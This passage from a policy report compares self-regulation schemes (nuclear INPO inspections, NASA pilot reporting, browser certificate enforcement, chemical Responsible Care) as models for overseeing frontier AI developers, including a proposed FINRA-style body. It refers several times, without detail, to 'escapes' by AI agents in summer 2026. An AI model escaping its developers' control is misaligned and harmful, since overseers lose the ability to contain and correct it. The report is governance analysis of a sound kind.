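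Facebook's case shows how securities law can add to consumer law. In 2019, on the same day as the FTC settlement, Facebook agreed to pay $100 million to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC alleged that Facebook had warned investors that someone might misuse its users' data, even though it had known for more than two years that Cambridge Analytica had already done so. A listed AI developer takes a similar risk if it describes an escape by its agents as a mere possibility after one has happened. Anthropic disclosed its summer incidents before the offering, so it would have been foolish to present them as mere possibilities.

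Securities law, though, adds only modest force to safety promises. Courts usually dismiss claims based on general statements such as "we take safety seriously", because no reasonable investor relies on them. A company can also protect itself by telling investors that it may change its policies. The law protects shareholders, who may profit when a company skips an expensive test, and they have a claim only if the truth comes out and the share price falls. Google and Meta have been subject to these rules for years, yet the Future of Life Institute found that both weakened their pledges to pause.

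A stock market listing is most useful for enforcing specific claims of fact. If Anthropic told investors that an outside auditor had examined every model it released, when the auditor had examined only half, the company could face action under securities law even if California regulators never noticed.

### What the first cases would show

Most early websites could decline to promise anything, and the FTC could seldom fine a company until it had broken a promise twice. In an important change, California now requires large AI developers to publish a framework and can fine them the first time they ignore it. But no regulator has announced a fine under SB 53, the RAISE Act or the EU's rules for general-purpose models, and companies still decide most of what they promise under the American laws.

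A California case about a missing document would resemble most Safe Harbor enforcement, in which regulators mainly pursued lapsed paperwork. A case over a test that a developer promised but did not run would be much better evidence that the law can be enforced against conduct. The Midas Project's complaint would be harder still to decide, because a court would have to interpret an unclear framework. Vague wording would become risky for developers if the court asked what an ordinary reader would understand, as the FTC does with advertising. But if the court accepted any reasonable reading the company offered, lawyers would advise every developer to write vaguely.

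In Europe, it is still undecided whether the Commission can examine what happens before a model's release. This matters because, if the research exemption covers the summer's escapes, the largest available fines will not apply to some of the most dangerous work.

Developers will also change their frameworks after a first penalty, and anyone can compare the versions. If a company is fined for skipping a test it promised to run, other developers may start running that kind of test, or they may delete it from their frameworks. Google's refusal to promise fact-checks in 2025 suggests that some will delete it unless the law requires them to keep it.

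## Where has industry self-regulation lasted?

Self-regulation has lasted in a few industries, where companies have policed one another for years and sometimes punished large members severely. American nuclear operators have inspected one another's plants since the early 1980s, and browser makers have driven major sellers of website security certificates out of the business. These schemes had several things that the privacy codes lacked.

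### Nuclear operators inspect one another

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By December the industry had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit that holds plants to stricter standards than the law requires. Every company licensed to run a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to it.

The operators probably acted more out of fear that a second accident would close every plant than out of concern about sharing the bill for one. Jack Devanney, who writes a blog on nuclear power, thinks they acted because the Price-Anderson Act had made them one another's insurers. Under that law, every reactor's owner must contribute if the damage from one accident exceeds the plant's own insurance. But in 1979 an owner could owe at most $5 million per reactor.

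The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO in 2011 as a possible model for oil companies. An inspection team then had about 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that one visit. They spent two weeks analysing the plant's data, two weeks on site and up to two more writing their report. INPO now varies team size with a plant's record, but still visits each plant about every two years and watches operators handle simulated emergencies, according to a section it wrote for NRC's *The United States of America Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026).

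Each plant gets a score from 1, the best, to 5, and the inspectors brief the utility's chief executive in person. As of 2011, INPO's president also gathered all the chief executives in a private room once a year and showed them every plant's score. Anyone whose plant had a 4 had to explain it on the spot. A 5 meant a shutdown, though no plant had received a 5 since the late 1980s.

The scores also affect what a utility pays for insurance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual company that insures plants against on-site damage, receives INPO's reports and charges highly rated plants less. An owner that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had equivalent oversight. By 2011 no owner had tried this, and the oil spill commission expected the insurer's board to quickly discuss cancelling the cover of any that did.

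INPO can complain to a utility's board of directors and suspend its membership, but it relies on the legal force of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, which can close the plant. In December 1984, INPO's inspectors began reporting serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where some workers were asleep on the job. Letters and further inspections did not fix the problems. The NRC ordered a shutdown in March 1987, and when the owner submitted a plan to restart, an INPO panel criticized it so harshly that several top executives lost their jobs. INPO had needed the NRC's order to get its way, but other utilities took it seriously afterward.

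The public never sees the scores. INPO argues that plant staff would stop speaking frankly if outsiders could read its reports. Secrecy seems to do less harm here than at the Global Network Initiative because the people who see the results can make a bad score expensive. This suggests that accountability does not always require publicity.

American plants now have far fewer emergency shutdowns than in the 1980s, but the improvement is not all due to INPO, because the NRC tightened its own rules over the same period. Plants also had a financial reason to avoid shutdowns. Recovering from even a simple one costs about $10 million, according to an INPO executive cited in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026). INPO has also missed serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor's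 lid, leaving only a thin inner lining, and neither INPO nor the NRC had caught it. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has criticised both for not inspecting plants rigorously enough and has asked whether an industry-funded body can be impartial.

New companies are testing whether joining INPO is really voluntary. Camacho reported in April 2026 that only one of the nine companies in a federal programme for new reactor designs had joined INPO's scheme for reactor suppliers. Most of the others have never built a reactor, and an adviser to one said it was too early to commit. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, has defended plans for fewer federal inspections by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. If the NRC does less because it relies on INPO, INPO will have less regulatory backing when a company ignores it.

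### Pilots report their own mistakes

In December 1974 a TWA crew misunderstood an instruction about when to descend, and their airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. A United crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the same mountain, but only United's pilots had been warned about it.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a programme for reporting near misses in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which had no power to punish them, took over collecting the reports. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?* (2026), the pilot and former United Nations official Gabriel Accascina describes straying into restricted airspace because another radio call had drowned out part of the controller's message. He reported it to NASA, which protected his identity, and filing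 promptly gave him limited immunity for an accidental violation. NASA keeps individual reports confidential but publishes the lessons for every pilot.

According to the oil spill commission, major aviation accidents fell from 14 or 15 a year in the 1950s to four or five by 1991, while the number of flights grew at least tenfold. Much of that improvement came from jet engines, radar and regulation, and some of it predates NASA's reporting system. The system is also only partly self-regulation, because one public agency runs it and another grants the immunity. It does show that people will report their own errors for decades if reporting is safer for them than keeping quiet.

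Accascina compares it with a proposal from the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software, for companies to share reports of AI security incidents. Under the draft, participating organisations would run the exchange and governments would only observe, so the exchange would have no equivalent of NASA. He wants reports to stay confidential but lessons to be public by default. A reader replied that air traffic controllers can see a plane in the wrong place without any report, whereas the public usually learns of an AI system's escape only when a company discloses it. This difference is serious because an AI developer that expects nobody to find out has much less reason to accept the bargain that pilots accept.

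### Browser makers and website certificates

The internet has its own example of strict private enforcement. When someone visits a bank's website, the browser checks a certificate, a small file in which an issuing company vouches that the site belongs to the bank. Google, Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla each decide which issuers their software trusts. An issuer they drop has almost nothing left to sell, because visitors to its customers' sites see a security warning.

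Any trusted certificate issuer can vouch for any website, so one careless issuer can put any site and its users at risk. In 2011 a hacker broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch issuer, and created more than 500 false certificates. Someone used one to impersonate Google to people in Iran. The browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar's certificates, and the company went bankrupt within weeks.

Google's engineers then designed public logs to expose bad certificates sooner. An issuer submits each new certificate to a log that anyone can search. The log is built so that nobody can delete an entry without detection. It returns a signed receipt, and Chrome now rejects new public certificates that lack receipts. A bank can therefore watch the logs for certificates in its name that it never requested.

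By Google's count, Symantec had issued more than 30% of the certificates valid on the web in 2015. That September, a certificate for google.com that Symantec had issued without Google's permission appeared in the logs. Symantec said it had been running tests and counted 23 such certificates. Google found more in the logs, and Symantec eventually admitted to another 164 for existing websites and 2,458 for domains that nobody had registered. In January 2017 an independent researcher, Andrew Ayer, found another batch. Google concluded that Symantec had supervised its partners so poorly that at least 30,000 certificates were suspect. Symantec called this exaggerated and acknowledged only 127 as improper.

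Google and Mozilla decided to phase out trust in Symantec's certificates. Symantec sold the business to a competitor, DigiCert, in 2017, and Chrome stopped accepting the old certificates in stages during 2018. The penalty took three years, partly because dropping such a large issuer overnight would have broken many websites. It was still far harsher than any penalty imposed under a privacy code, and no government ordered it. The browser makers did much the same to Entrust, another established issuer, in 2024.

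A privacy certifier such as TRUSTe lost a fee when it expelled a member, while a browser maker loses little by dropping an issuer and may lose users if it doesn't. But this arrangement gives a few companies great power. Google began issuing certificates itself in 2017, so it was judging a competitor in Symantec, which could not appeal to an independent panel as a company harmed by ICANN can. The logs and Mozilla's public discussions at least let outsiders check the evidence.

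### The chemical industry's "velvet glove"

American chemical companies had a strong shared reason to improve. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and by 1990 only 14% of Americans viewed the industry favourably. Their trade association launched Responsible Care in 1989 and made it a condition of membership. The programme's codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. Companies graded their own progress. A member of the association's board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had never expelled a company for falling short.

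King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether this worked. They used the toxic emissions reports that factories must file with the government, covering 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted chemicals by toxicity, then estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally emit. A plant that emitted more than the estimate counted as dirty, and one whose excess shrank from year to year counted as improving.

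Companies that joined tended to be dirtier than others in their line of business, and after joining they improved more slowly than non-members. But when King and Lenox compared each company only with its own past, the difference was no longer statistically significant, and they warn against concluding that the programme made members worse. They also found no sign that it made members cleaner. The whole industry's weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully advertise large reductions that the programme had not caused.

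Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, reached a more negative conclusion using data up to 2001 and a different method of accounting for companies choosing whether to join. They estimated that membership raised a plant's pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants, about as much as the industry normally cut in four years.

The programme looks better on accidents. Estimates for the same years suggest that membership prevented between 0.66 and 2.99 accidents per 100 plants a year. The range is too wide to estimate the size of the effect precisely, but a reduction is plausible because an explosion makes the news and hurts every chemical company, while a slight rise in emissions does little of either. An industry may therefore work to prevent failures that hurt all its members and neglect harms that fall mostly on people living nearby.

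From 2005 the association required members to be certified by an outside auditor. According to the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King thought his research had helped the programme achieve its promise, but later results are discouraging. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) found no discernible effect of certification on emissions at 821 plants. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) found no significant average effect on accidents either. An outside audit seems to change little unless someone acts on a bad result.

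### Comparing the schemes

The table compares these cases with the internet schemes and frontier AI. "Outside sanction" means a penalty imposed by someone other than the offender, and "shared loss" means that one company's accident hurts every company in the industry.

| Scheme | Outside sanction | Independent information | Costly exit | Shared loss | Regulator behind it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
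| Nuclear inspections | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pilots' incident reports | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Website certificates | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| Responsible Care before 2005 | No | Partly | No | Yes | Partly |
| Privacy codes | Rarely | Partly | No | No | Partly |
| Privacy seals | Rarely | Partly | No | No | Partly |
| ICANN's contracts | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | Partly |
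| Do Not Track | No | No | No | No | No |
| Frontier AI, December 2026 | Partly | Partly | No | Perhaps | Partly |

The coding is original to this report and was done knowing how each scheme turned out, which makes it easier to find a "yes" for the successes. This small number of cases cannot prove a cause, but it can count against simple explanations. The chemical companies in Responsible Care all stood to lose from a disaster at any one of them, yet the program did little about pollution, so a common fear of disaster is not enough. Browser makers punished Symantec without a regulator, so private gatekeepers can sometimes do a regulator's job.

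The explanation that best fits the record is that self-regulation lasts when participants would lose a lot by leaving. Nuclear operators, certificate issuers and domain registries all depended on something that another organisation could take away, while a website could drop a privacy code and lose almost nothing. The pilots' scheme is an exception, perhaps because participants provide information and don't have to give up anything profitable.

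### Which conditions frontier AI meets

The leading American developers are few enough to meet in one room, as the nuclear executives do. State laws provide some outside sanction through fines, and METR's assessments provide some independent information. But a company could leave the September 2026 accord without losing its customers, its chips or its right to release models.

It is harder to say whether developers would share the loss after an accident. A disaster could lead governments to restrict all of them, much as Three Mile Island halted the growth of American nuclear power for decades. But the escapes of summer 2026 did not stop investors from buying Anthropic's shares that November, and customers may move from a disgraced developer to a rival.

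That rivalry is the biggest difference from nuclear power. In 1979 most American utilities had a local monopoly, so a utility that shut a reactor for repairs did not lose customers to another utility. King and Lenox also list reduced competition among the ways INPO differs from Responsible Care. RAND, which compared seven American security regimes for lessons on frontier AI, also says competitive pressure raises doubts about self-regulation.

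Suppose there are six developers, and a serious accident at any one of them would cost each of them $100 billion. A precaution costs $0.5 billion and cuts one company's chance of an accident by one percentage point, which saves that company an expected $1 billion. The company would take the precaution if those were the only effects. But if the precaution also delays a model and sends $2 billion of business to rivals, the company loses an expected $1.5 billion by acting alone.

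If all six take the precaution, none loses business to the others, and each pays $0.5 billion to avoid an expected loss of about $6 billion. Each would still be tempted to cheat. A company that skipped the precaution while the others took it would save $0.5 billion and win perhaps $2 billion of business, while adding $1 billion to its own expected loss. It would come out $1.5 billion ahead, so fear of a shared disaster would not keep companies in the agreement without a penalty larger than that.

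No one can yet impose such a penalty. Companies that rent out computing power could refuse to serve a developer that broke its promises, as browser makers refuse to trust a careless certificate issuer. But Google, Microsoft and Amazon both sell computing power and build models, and turning away a large customer would cost them much more than dropping Symantec cost Google. Developers could also copy the nuclear operators and form a mutual insurer that demands inspections, but it would have little influence over a company rich enough to go without insurance.

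### A supervised body modelled on finance

A law could create the missing gatekeeper. In American finance, FINRA inspects and disciplines brokers under rules it writes, while the SEC approves those rules and hears appeals. *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the head of Google DeepMind wants a similar body to vet frontier models before release and to slow the industry if necessary.

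Within a week of that report, the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator of this kind, with input from industry, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). According to 华尔街见闻's summary of the same Bloomberg story, *报道：美国考虑设立类似FINRA的监管机构，来审查顶尖AI模型*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped draft the plan, under which the body would report to the SEC. The plan then stalled, leaving the companies' own standards authority without a federal supervisor.

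A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, writing as Mark, has sketched how a supervised body might work. It could require experts to attack every model before release to find dangerous flaws. Each developer would have a seat on the board, alongside independent directors approved by the supervising agency. Developers would lend the body safety researchers, as utilities lend engineers to INPO. They would also pay fees, which would let it offer market salaries, something a government agency usually cannot do.

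The design directly addresses the race between developers, because a test that all of them must run gives none a head start. If the law bars non-members from releasing frontier models, a developer that leaves also loses the right to release them. A statute could also remove the risk that rivals break competition law by privately agreeing to delay their products.

Mark concedes that the industry might capture the body but says any system of regulation faces this risk. Giving companies board seats need not ruin it, since utility executives dominate INPO's board. Lobbying may do more damage. The oil spill commission found that the American Petroleum Institute could not be trusted to set drilling standards because it was also the oil industry's chief lobbyist. One industry representative said the institute's safety standards increasingly reflected the "lowest common denominator". INPO does not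 lobby for nuclear power, and an AI body would be wise to copy that rule.

Courts also limit how much government power the Constitution lets a private body hold, and this problem is harder to design around. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a brokerage before the SEC had reviewed the decision. An AI body might therefore have to wait for an agency's approval before blocking a model, which could delay action when the danger is urgent. Kevin Frazier, who teaches law at the University of Texas, examines the question in a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026).

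Self-regulation in finance has also failed when the supervisor was weak. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...*, accepts a narrow role for industry bodies but says that they cannot replace public oversight. The clearest failure was a voluntary programme from 2004, in which the SEC let the largest investment banks assess much of their own risk. The agency's chairman ended it in 2008, calling it "fundamentally flawed", after Bear Stearns and other banks had badly underestimated how much a fall in house prices would hurt them.

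Frazier writes in the abstract that the government currently lacks the capacity to detect the risks of advanced AI or judge developers' safeguards. This is a good reason to use the industry's experts, but an agency that cannot judge a model will also struggle to judge the body that approved it. The NRC can tell when INPO has been too lenient because it sends its own inspectors into the same plants. An AI supervisor would need the staff, computing power and legal right to repeat the industry body's tests itself.
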